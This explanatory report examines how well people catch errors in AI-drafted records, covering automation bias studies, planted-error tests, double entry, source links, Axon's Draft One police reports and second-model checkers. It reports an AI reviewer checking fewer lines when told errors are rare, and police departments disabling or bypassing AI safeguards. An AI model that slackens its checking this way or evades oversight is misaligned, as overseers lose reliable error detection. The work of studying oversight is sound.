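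Language models often give repeated claims too much weight. According to *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), Schuster and colleagues found across 13 models that repeating a claim from a less credible source could make models prefer it to one from a more credible source. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes another experiment, GroupQA, in which paraphrases of one argument changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of varied documents. This is a particular problem for government files because summaries paraphrase their sources, which makes the repetition harder for software to find than identical passages.

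*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models took at least some kinds of shared source into account when weighing repeated claims, but that they accepted a wrong answer more often if they already considered it plausible. A model that found the London patient's false but believable diabetes diagnosis in two documents might have treated it as well established.

Studies of "correlation neglect" and the "illusion of consensus" cited in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) suggest that people also mistake repeated claims for independent evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) explains that journalists avoid this mistake with a rule: when a newsroom wants two sources for a story, it counts independent sources, not publications. Officials could apply the same rule if every statement in a summary named the document it came from.

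## Experiments on whether people notice a machine's mistakes

In the hypothetical office that copied 100,000 records to four other systems, reviewers caught 60% of the errors in time. Researchers measure real detection rates by planting mistakes and counting how many of them reviewers find. The rates range from about 20% to about 90%, depending mainly on the kind of mistake and who is looking.

### A fallible aid in a simulated cockpit

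Much of the research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report for the US space agency NASA, describes the design. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge went into its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marker on the map, the student had to press the correct button. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

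There were 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students with only the instruments missed 3% of them. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though their instruments contradicted the aid.

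Both failures can happen with records. A caseworker who relies on a summary can miss a second detention because the machine did not flag it. A doctor who believed the false diabetes entry in the London patient's file would be following the machine's error.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events on average, compared with 84 for the others. On the 88 events the aid handled properly, they got 83 right and the others 72, which outweighed their roughly six extra mistakes on the other 12. A manager who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect that the aided students missed more than ten times as many unannounced events.

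Too much faith in the aid doesn't seem to explain this, since students believed on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. But those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more mistakes of both kinds.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some learned in training that they must verify each one. None of these made a measurable difference. But students whose training explained automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. They still missed nearly two in six unannounced events, about as many as everyone else.

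The result for pairs is discouraging for offices that rely on a second signature. The second student was also working through 75 multiplication problems, but a team manager with a caseload is similarly busy. In Victoria, a manager signed off the child protection report that counted the doll as a point in the parents' favour.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a more realistic simulator. On a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, Aviation Today reports. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire that they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People can evidently be wrong about how they use a machine, so there is reason for caution when asylum caseworkers say that no summary influenced their decisions.

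The students had ten seconds to notice a gauge while flying, whereas a caseworker might have an hour to review a file. But the caseworker first has to decide that the transcript is worth opening.

### Checking figures and notes against their sources

An experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is closer to office work. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a website for paid online tasks and asked them to check figures supposedly extracted by AI from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

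People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of the figures with a slip such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that were in the table but broke a rule about what counted, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. One such rule was that the figure had to cover the whole company.

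An office that extracts income from payslips would face the same problem. A checker can catch a figure of £1,420 that is not on the payslip. But if the model returns pay before tax when the benefit rules call for pay after tax, the figure will be on the payslip, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. The contract tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs may have made this type of error a thousand times, if its $34 million figure really was the limit for small businesses.

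Participants also didn't slow down when a figure was wrong. They spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with an error and 55 seconds on screens without one.

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also threw out fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Typing in the right value is also the step during which the summariser in the London diabetes case got distracted. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which is mild evidence against the idea that a good start makes people careless.

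Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered a survey about these attitudes a week earlier. Those who were less keen on AI and automation found more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. An office that asks its most enthusiastic staff to pilot a tool may therefore be choosing the people least likely to notice its mistakes.

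These participants were not professionals, and they received £1.95 for the whole task. Several tests with clinicians suggest that expertise helps, but that experts also struggle to notice omissions.

| Planted or known mistake | Who checked | Share found | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in a figure, such as swapped digits | Online workers | 82% | Beck and colleagues |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | Online workers | 77% | Beck and colleagues |
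| Figure that breaks a definition | Online workers | 31% | Beck and colleagues |
| Omissions, with the source document alongside | Clinicians | 50% | Fox and colleagues |
| Missing words in text | 12 radiologists | 62% (range 42–92%) | Fox and colleagues |

Fox and colleagues took the last two figures from other researchers' work and regard the 50% as an optimistic upper bound. A missing word is easier to find than a missing fact, because the sentence around it may no longer make sense. Even so, the best of the 12 radiologists found more than twice as many as the worst, so one reviewer's detection rate is a poor predictor of a colleague's.

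*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with higher scores, which used 200 radiology reports with planted errors. Senior radiologists found 89% of the errors, and less senior doctors found 80%. The errors included spelling mistakes and confusions between left and right as well as omissions, so the average probably overstates how well the readers found omissions. The fastest reader took about 25 seconds per report.

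People who check carefully in an experiment may not do so at work. In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians said they verified about 70% of the text that AI drafted for them. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had already run into errors checked more. The survey couldn't show whether clinicians were skipping the safe passages or skimming.

### Doctors and deliberately flawed advice

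*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got accurate suggestions, and the other got suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

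All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. When registering the trial, Akhtar (2025, *Trust or Verify?*) wrote that the course covered how to evaluate a model's output as well as how to write prompts. The course evidently didn't fully protect participants from errors in the model's advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. The model's age matters less here than usual because the researchers deliberately put the errors in the advice.

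*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which gives the clearest figures on experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
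|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A clear difference appeared only when the software was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists were misled more than half the time. A hospital that monitored its staff while the software was working well could easily conclude that junior doctors check it as well as senior ones. The experiment did not involve a language model, and wrong suggestions were far more common than they should be in a product on sale.

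Language models add a fluent explanation to the suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI skin-diagnosis tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among people without medical training, a persuasive explanation increased trust in the tool's answer whether or not the answer was correct. Their accuracy improved by about 13% when the answer was correct. The effect of the explanations fell sharply with clinical training but didn't disappear. This matters for records because the person checking them is often not an expert. GP practices, for instance, usually give hospital letters to an administrator.

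The problem is clearest in difficult cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model got 76 of them wrong. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them much more accurate on the questions the model got right, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy on the ones it got wrong. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

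Offices that use confidence routing, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for injury codes, send human coders the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. If the screen also displays the model's best guess, coders may agree with it in the cases where an independent opinion is most useful. The office could hide the guess until the coder has chosen a code, but this would take some time, and coders would lose the help on cases where the guess was right.

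### Advice that fits a stereotype

Experiments in the public sector give less support than these results to the idea that people simply defer to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested civil servants and citizens and found little general automation bias. They did find some selective acceptance, in which people were readier to follow advice about a person when it matched a stereotype of that person's group.

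With selective acceptance, a false statement's chance of surviving depends on whom the record describes, whereas it would be about the same for everyone if reviewers trusted the machine equally in every case. Suppose a model wrongly adds "has missed several appointments" to the files of 100 pensioners and 100 young men. Reviewers find the claim odd for the pensioners and delete it from 80 of their files, but from only 50 of the young men's. The office's overall detection rate of 65% doesn't show that 50 young men are left with a false entry, compared with 20 pensioners.

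General warnings about computer error might not help much, since a reviewer who expects a claim to be true could accept it from a colleague too. An office would have to measure its detection rate separately for different groups. The model's errors may also match what the reviewer already expects. Rickman found that Gemma described older women's needs in milder terms than men's. A social worker who expects older women to cope well would have little reason to object to such a summary.

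People also reject good advice from machines, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews research on this tendency and identifies the type of task and the level of automation as signs of whether aversion or over-reliance will dominate. Complex tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance, and having to answer to other people for a decision reduces it. The same caseworker might therefore check summaries properly when work is light and accept them unchecked when the backlog grows. These factors may also partly explain why people under pressure in a cockpit readily followed the machine while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants did not, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

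### When errors become rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target, much as airport screeners search X-ray images for weapons. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. After a long run of pictures without a target, people tend to answer "nothing there" too quickly. Some of the misses seem to be hasty responses rather than failures to see the target, because people can fix them when given a chance to change their last answer.

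*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) also found this effect among people who label data for AI systems, who missed a larger share of targets as the targets became rarer. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items contained one.

Pooling several opinions then stopped helping. If each of nine people independently misses a target 55% of the time, a majority of them will miss it about 62% of the time. Majority voting makes a group better than its members only if the members are right more than half the time. An office with several reviewers could instead investigate whenever any of them objects, but it would get many more false alarms.

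The same thing may happen when an official compares a summary with a transcript, but this is an inference. Reading is different from searching a picture, and a false sentence doesn't look different from a true one the way a gun looks different from a hairdryer. Still, the inference is plausible, and it suggests that the 77% and 82% detection rates for extracted figures may be higher than real offices would achieve, since most of the figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong.

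*Counting the Bandages* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from an AI model that checked financial briefs drafted by another model. The reviewer could look up the companies' real statements one line at a time. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it looked up fewer lines if the rate was lower. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it still lets some errors through. People may check less for similar reasons, though this test can't show whether they do.

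*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues from the low-prevalence effect that verifying a highly accurate model could cost more than verifying a poor one. The argument has some merit, but a better model will usually still leave fewer errors in the files, as applying Wolfe's percentages to 10,000 records illustrates.

| | Half of the records wrong | 1% of the records wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 5,000 | 100 |
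| Share missed | 7% | 30% |
| Errors found | 4,650 | 70 |
| Errors left | 350 | 30 |
| Records read per error found | About 2 | About 143 |

Reviewers do worse in the second column, but the files end up with far fewer errors. The harm from inattention is also limited. If reviewers now catch 60% of errors, 40% remain in the files. A new model that makes fewer than 40% as many errors as the old one will therefore leave fewer errors in the files, even if reviewers stop catching any.

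The last row is more worrying for the future of review, because a manager who pays someone to read 143 records for every error found will be tempted to give that person more records or end the check. *Flow-by-Flow* also points out that if AI triples the number of applications an agency receives while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5).

Rare errors are also harder on the people whose records contain them, because an official who knows that 99% of records are right has good reason to believe the file over someone like Rahinah Ibrahim who says it is wrong.

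### Rules that require human oversight

Many governments allow officials to use algorithms only if a person oversees the final decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green points out that legislators have largely assumed this oversight works without checking whether people can do it. Green argues that if people can't, these rules make things worse by reducing scrutiny of a tool without fixing its flaws.

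Ministers' defence of the asylum summaries shows how this can happen. When asked about inaccurate summaries, they said caseworkers must read all the evidence. This shifted attention from the tool to the caseworker, and the tool went live with its known failure rate. The caseworker may also be blamed later. When Annie invented a diagnosis, the NHS called the result human error.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that organisations often adopt AI to improve on human experts, yet then ask those same experts to catch its mistakes. It finds the evidence mixed but not hopeless, since people have identified automated systems' errors in several studies and researchers know something about what helps them do so.

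According to *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations with AI-drafted notes, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. An organisation that wants similar results has to allow time for this editing.

A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, often over a debt, so nobody on the defendant's side can point out a wrong address or an inflated balance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps reviewers check these cases and cites passages to support its answers. In 204 paired comparisons, people with the tool were faster and more accurate than people without it. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt, and 48%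 fewer about the debtor's address.

This result is compatible with the trial of the 44 physicians, because the court researchers tested a tool that was mostly right, while the medical researchers had corrupted the advice on purpose. The students in the simulator showed both effects, doing better overall with the aid but worse whenever it failed. Citations probably helped as well, because a reviewer who can see the passage behind an answer doesn't have to search a whole file to check it.

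The better reply to Green is that oversight can work when reviewers have enough time, the evidence to check against, and the authority to act on what they find. Several officials in these cases lacked at least one of these. The visa officer in 2005 had no time to phone the FBI agents. A social worker whose council has deleted the transcript must rely on memory. Some staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs had 255 characters to defend a contract, and many could not see who made the final decision.

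Green's objection still applies to any rule that requires a reviewer but doesn't require these conditions or doesn't ask anyone to measure the result. An agency that wants to rely on human oversight could measure how many errors its reviewers catch, for instance by planting known errors among the records, before telling the public that a person checks everything.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article explicitly names automation bias as something they must be able to remain aware of. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors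 that overseers must detect.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include some decisions about public benefits and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as certain medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, so an agency might argue that a summariser is exempt.

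In a flight simulator experiment, students who had learned about automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid, but were no better at noticing what the aid had failed to mention. This suggests that requiring people to be aware of automation bias is only a limited safeguard.

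## Checks applied to every record

Reminding reviewers to verify a machine's work does little to help them catch the errors they usually miss, but an office can change how it checks records. It can have two people make each record separately and compare the versions, link every sentence to its source, plant false entries to see who notices them, or have a second model check the first. These checks catch different errors, and the most thorough can use up much of the time the machine saved.

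### Reading over and typing twice

Researchers who type up paper questionnaires have tested ways of catching mistakes. In visual checking, a person compares the entries on the screen with the paper. In double entry, someone types everything a second time, and software lists the fields where the two versions differ.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to visual checking, double entry or typing once with no check. Each student entered 30 data sheets containing six types of data. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry (2,958% more) and was not significantly better than no check. These errors gave two thirds of the visual checkers the wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of a questionnaire's consistency. Some were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

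Other experiments found smaller gaps. *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) found that visual checking left 14 times as many errors as double entry. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), an experiment from the same university, found that visual checking left only 2.4 times as many, and that double entry took 45% longer. The ratio probably varies so much because double entry leaves very few errors. If it leaves two instead of one, the ratio halves.

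*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* also tested reading the data aloud as a check. People reading alone left twice as many errors as double entry did, and pairs, in which one partner read to the other, left 4.7 times as many.

The advantage of double entry seems smaller outside the laboratory. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from medical studies published between 1978 and 2008. The last column of the table below applies these rates to a record with 20 fields, assuming that errors in different fields are independent.

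| Method | Wrong fields | Records with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in patients' notes | 6.57% | 74% |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% | 14% |
| Typing a form once | 0.29% | 5.6% |
| Typing a form twice | 0.14% | 2.8% |

In the studies, double entry, where everything is typed twice, had about half the error rate of single entry. Few of the studies were controlled experiments, so teams that used double entry may have differed in other ways from teams that didn't. Some single-entry systems also had software that rejected impossible values, which would narrow the gap.

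For an office that uses language models, the top row matters most. People who had to find facts in a patient's notes made more than 20 times as many errors per field as people who typed from a completed form. A model that extracts figures or writes summaries does the harder of these two jobs. If it picks the wrong income from a payslip, typing that figure twice won't catch the mistake.

### Why a second version works

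Suppose a second clerk types Dana Reed's pay from her payslip without seeing the first clerk's entry. The second clerk enters £1,240, the database already contains £1,420, and the software flags the difference without either clerk having to notice it. A supervisor reviewing the first entry would have to spot two swapped digits in an ordinary-looking wage, probably after checking dozens of correct ones.

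With double entry, a typing error goes undetected only if both clerks get the same field wrong in the same way. If each gets 1% of fields wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in one field out of 10,000, and even then the two wrong values will probably differ. To do as well, a visual checker reviewing one clerk's entries would have to find at least 99 of the 100 errors in those 10,000 fields.

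In practice, two clerks' mistakes are not fully independent. If they were, squaring Garza and colleagues' 0.29% error rate for single entry would give fewer than one error in 100,000 fields, but their pooled rate for double entry was 140 in 100,000. Two clerks can misread the same smudged 7, and the person who settles a mismatch can choose the wrong value. Double entry also can't detect a mistake on the form itself, so it would have missed the wrong boxes on Kevin Kelley's watchlist form.

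Two versions of a record can therefore match and still contain errors. In *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, staff at four research sites entered data twice, and the two versions differed in between 0.02% and 2.12% of values. After supervisors corrected the differences, the project reported a final data entry error rate of 0% at every site. That figure leaves out any mistake that both typists made. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, a double-entry review of lung function tests still had six errors in 1,100 values, including two wrong record numbers and a man recorded as a woman. A program that copied the numbers directly from the standardised test reports gave consistent results for all 100 tests. If reliable data already exist in a usable form, as contract values did in USASpending, an office should copy them rather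 than have a person or a model extract them again.

Summaries are harder to compare than fields. Two accurate summaries of an asylum interview will share few sentences, so software can't simply list the differences. Instead, a second caseworker could read the transcript without seeing the model's summary and list every detention, injury and threat. Comparing this list with the summary would reveal omissions, such as a night in detention in 2023.

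This would be expensive, because a second full reading would take far longer than the 23 minutes the tool saved in the Home Office pilot. The two versions would also disagree often, as experts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics did on about three injury codes in ten. A third person would have to settle each difference. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a study in which people extracting data from research articles differed from the reference answers about 30% of the time, whatever their experience. An office could reduce the cost by making a second version only of the facts that would do most harm if wrong or missing, such as allergies, current medicines or a child's injuries.

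### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer can also supply the independent version if the software hides the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. This costs much less than using a second person and should reduce automation bias, since the reviewer can't defer to an answer they haven't seen.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three software designs with 199 people who made decisions about food with an AI's help. One design asked for the person's own decision first, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and a third showed the answer only on request. People who used these designs followed the AI's wrong answers less often than people who saw its answer and an explanation straight away. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. If an office lets its staff choose the design, they may well pick the one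 that catches the fewest errors.

In a 2022 study led by Riccardo Fogliato, 19 veterinary radiologists looked at X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't take longer overall. Asking for an answer first seems to make people rely less on the AI in general, which is useful only if their own answers are good.

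Memory also matters when people check a written record, which neither experiment tested. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, opposes letting police officers use AI to draft reports partly for this reason. In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, Stanley (2024) argues that officers should describe an incident before they see any video of it, because later information can change what they remember. An officer's own account gives a court a second piece of evidence alongside the camera recording, whereas a report that a model writes from the camera's audio and the officer approves only summarizes that recording. Stanley suggests that officers could instead dictate their own account for a computer to transcribe and tidy up, and that the department should keep the recording of the dictation.

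Stanley's argument is not backed by an experiment, but it applies equally well to social workers. After a home visit, a social worker could spend two minutes writing down the five facts that matter most and only then open the model's draft. The list would not catch every wrong date, but the social worker could use it to check the draft for omissions, and it would record what they remembered before the draft could alter their memory.

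### Links to the source

A source link connects a sentence in a summary to the passage it came from. The summaries in the Home Office pilot had none.

Suppose a summary says that police detained a claimant for a week in 2021 and threatened his sister, and each claim links to its source. The caseworker follows the first link and finds the detention on page 12. The second link leads to a passage where the claimant says only that the police asked where his sister lived. The caseworker can correct the sentence in under a minute without reading the other 49 pages.

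But the claimant also described on page 31 a night in detention in 2023, which the summary omits. Because the links are attached only to sentences in the summary, the caseworker could open every link, find that each passage supports its sentence, and still not learn about the detention.

Software could instead start from the transcript and highlight the passages that no sentence in the summary cites. In a 50-page interview that would be most of the text, so it would be more useful to highlight only the uncited passages that contain a date, an injury or a word such as "arrested". This would find the 2023 detention, though not a threat that the claimant described in unusual words.

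Links can also fail when readers treat them as proof without opening them, or when the cited passage is itself wrong. According to the technology blog Techdirt, a draft police report in Heber City, Utah, said that an officer had turned into a frog, because the body camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. A link would have led to a real passage in the transcript, but the officer also needed to know that the words came from a film.

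There is little direct evidence of how much links to source passages help reviewers detect errors. Reviewers of default judgments made far fewer errors with an AI tool that cited passages, but the comparison group had no tool, so the trial can't separate the effect of the citations from the effect of the tool's answers. A better test would give all reviewers the same summaries, with the same planted errors, and add links for half of them. The results should be reported separately for fabrications and omissions, because an average could hide a large improvement in detecting one and none in detecting the other.

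### How airports plant threats

Real bombs and guns are so rare that airport screeners are prone to miss them, a problem known as the low-prevalence effect. In 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced scanners that partly address this by showing screeners pictures of fictional weapons at random and recording their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

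The technique, called threat image projection, is now common around the world. The software adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who spots something presses a button and learns at once whether the weapon was planted. If it was, the planted image disappears and the screener examines the bag again. The planted images make targets less rare, provide feedback the job otherwise lacks, and let the airport measure how often screeners detect them.

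*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that detection rate reflects how well screeners find real threats. The study used four years of data from one European airport, covering 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests, and a score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% better odds of passing one.

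Scores on planted images overstated how well screeners performed, though. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for planted images. An earlier study found that about a third of planted images at one airport looked unrealistic, which makes them easier to spot. Screeners may also have recognised images they had seen before. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

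The screener study shows that planted images can measure attention, but not that they sustain it, because there was no comparison group of screeners who didn't see them.

An office could plant errors in summaries in much the same way, but measuring individual reviewers would be slow. At this airport, it took roughly 100 planted images per screener to rank screeners with even moderate reliability. If an office planted an error in 3% of summaries, a caseworker who read five a day would need almost three years to see 100 planted errors. A team of 50 would together see 100 in about 14 working days, enough for a rough estimate of the team's detection rate. If the team found 60 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval would be about 50% to 70%.

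The office could then estimate how many real errors its reviewers had missed. Suppose the team also found 90 real errors in that time. If it found 60% of the real errors, as it did with the planted ones, there were 150 in total, and 60 are still in the files. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. If the planted errors were so obvious that the team found 98 of the 100, the office would estimate that only two real errors remained.

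If a check plants realistic errors to test reviewers, the software must remove any missed errors before saving the record. Otherwise, the check will put false statements in people's files.

### Squirrels in police reports

Axon, an American company that makes police body cameras and Tasers, sells software called Draft One that transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses an OpenAI model to turn it into a draft report. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a police department can choose to have the software insert "obvious errors" into each draft. One example involves a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The officer can't submit the report or copy the text until the errors are gone.

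Axon's Draft One leaves bracketed gaps where the audio lacks a detail, and officers must fill or delete them before submitting the report. Axon's product manager called these gaps a proofreading check in OFFICER Magazine's *Reporting Live* (2024). Departments can also require a minimum amount of editing, and officers must type their name under a statement that the report is accurate. Axon's *Draft One* product card promotes a view that shows the transcript and video beside the draft.

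Removing a planted error, such as a sentence about squirrels, shows that an officer looked at the page, but not that the officer checked the facts. An officer can spot that sentence at a glance, but would notice that a report had confused two men's statements only by comparing it with the recording or remembering the incident well. An officer can likewise meet a minimum editing requirement by changing "stated" to "said" a few times. Axon says in its guide that the planted errors ensure careful reading, but gives no figures on whether officers who have them catch more real mistakes.

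The software blocks any report that still contains a planted error, such as a sentence about a squirrel. An officer who misses the error has to go back and look for it, rather than failing the test as an airport screener can. The department could learn more by recording how many officers try to submit a draft with the error still in it.

Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying of the feature that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". Axon set Draft One to exclude felonies and incidents that led to an arrest by default, but its executives said that most agencies using the product had enabled it for all incidents. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), which draws on reporting by Mother Jones, reports that some departments turned off the tools that indicate which reports AI wrote. Required checks can also fail.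 Axon told one Colorado department about a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

Some officers do edit carefully, but it takes time. In Manchester, New Hampshire, the criminologist Ian Adams compared how long officers with and without access to Draft One took from starting a report to filing it. Techdirt, citing Forbes, reports that the software saved no time because officers spent so long removing irrelevant material, fixing inaccuracies and adding facts it had missed. Most of them still believed it made them faster. The department stopped using it in 2024.

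### Keeping the machine's first draft

If a department keeps the model's original draft, a supervisor can compare it with the signed report to see what the officer changed. In a single case, the comparison would show whether a false sentence came from the model or the officer. Across thousands of reports, comparisons would show how often officers correct the model and whether it keeps making the same mistake.

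When EFF investigated Axon's Draft One in July 2025, the tool did not keep a draft after the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had told police and prosecutors that this was "by design". Defence lawyers might ask for saved drafts, and the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

Some departments couldn't list the reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that these reports were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, puts a disclosure at the bottom of each Draft One report, so it could search for the product's name. It found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

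California has since required police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), was signed in October 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. The report must name the AI program and disclose its use, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must also record who used the AI and which footage the AI worked from. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* passes these duties on to its staff. In a California State Senate press release, the head of the state's public defenders' association said that police narratives too often become the default truth.

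Axon appears to have adapted, since its March 2026 guide lists a report on the retention of original AI drafts. But officers can add details by speaking or typing to Draft One before it writes anything, and according to the guide, the software does not store these additions. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* defines a first draft as one "produced solely by artificial intelligence", but such a draft can contain claims that an officer supplied. If the claim that a suspect reached for his waistband appears in the draft but not in the audio, a lawyer may not be able to tell whether the model invented it or the officer added it.

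A saved draft also doesn't help count the errors an officer missed. When the signed report matches the draft, the draft may have had no errors or the officer may not have read it. Someone would have to check the report against the footage to find out.

### A second model as a checker

A second model can read every summary and transcript within minutes and doesn't get tired. How much it adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the existing check.

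Suppose two checks each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%. If they miss exactly the same errors, both will miss 40%, and the second check adds nothing. For two checks with the same miss rate *m*, the share that gets past both is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for identical ones. The table applies this to the 3,000 wrong records in the hypothetical office whose reviewers catch 60% of errors.

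| Correlation between misses | Share missed by both | Errors left out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 480 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 840 |
| 1 | 40% | 1,200 |

Several studies suggest that different language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or underlying architecture, and when they were more accurate. An office that upgrades both the model that writes its records and the model that checks them may therefore have fewer errors in total, but the checker may be less useful for catching those that remain.

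*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Those last two figures suggest a better use for several models than voting, which overrules a lone model that is right. An office could instead have a person review every answer on which the models disagree. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions, so they could have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. But with 15 models, at least one will also disagree with a large share of correct answers, and the reviewer will soon have a backlog.

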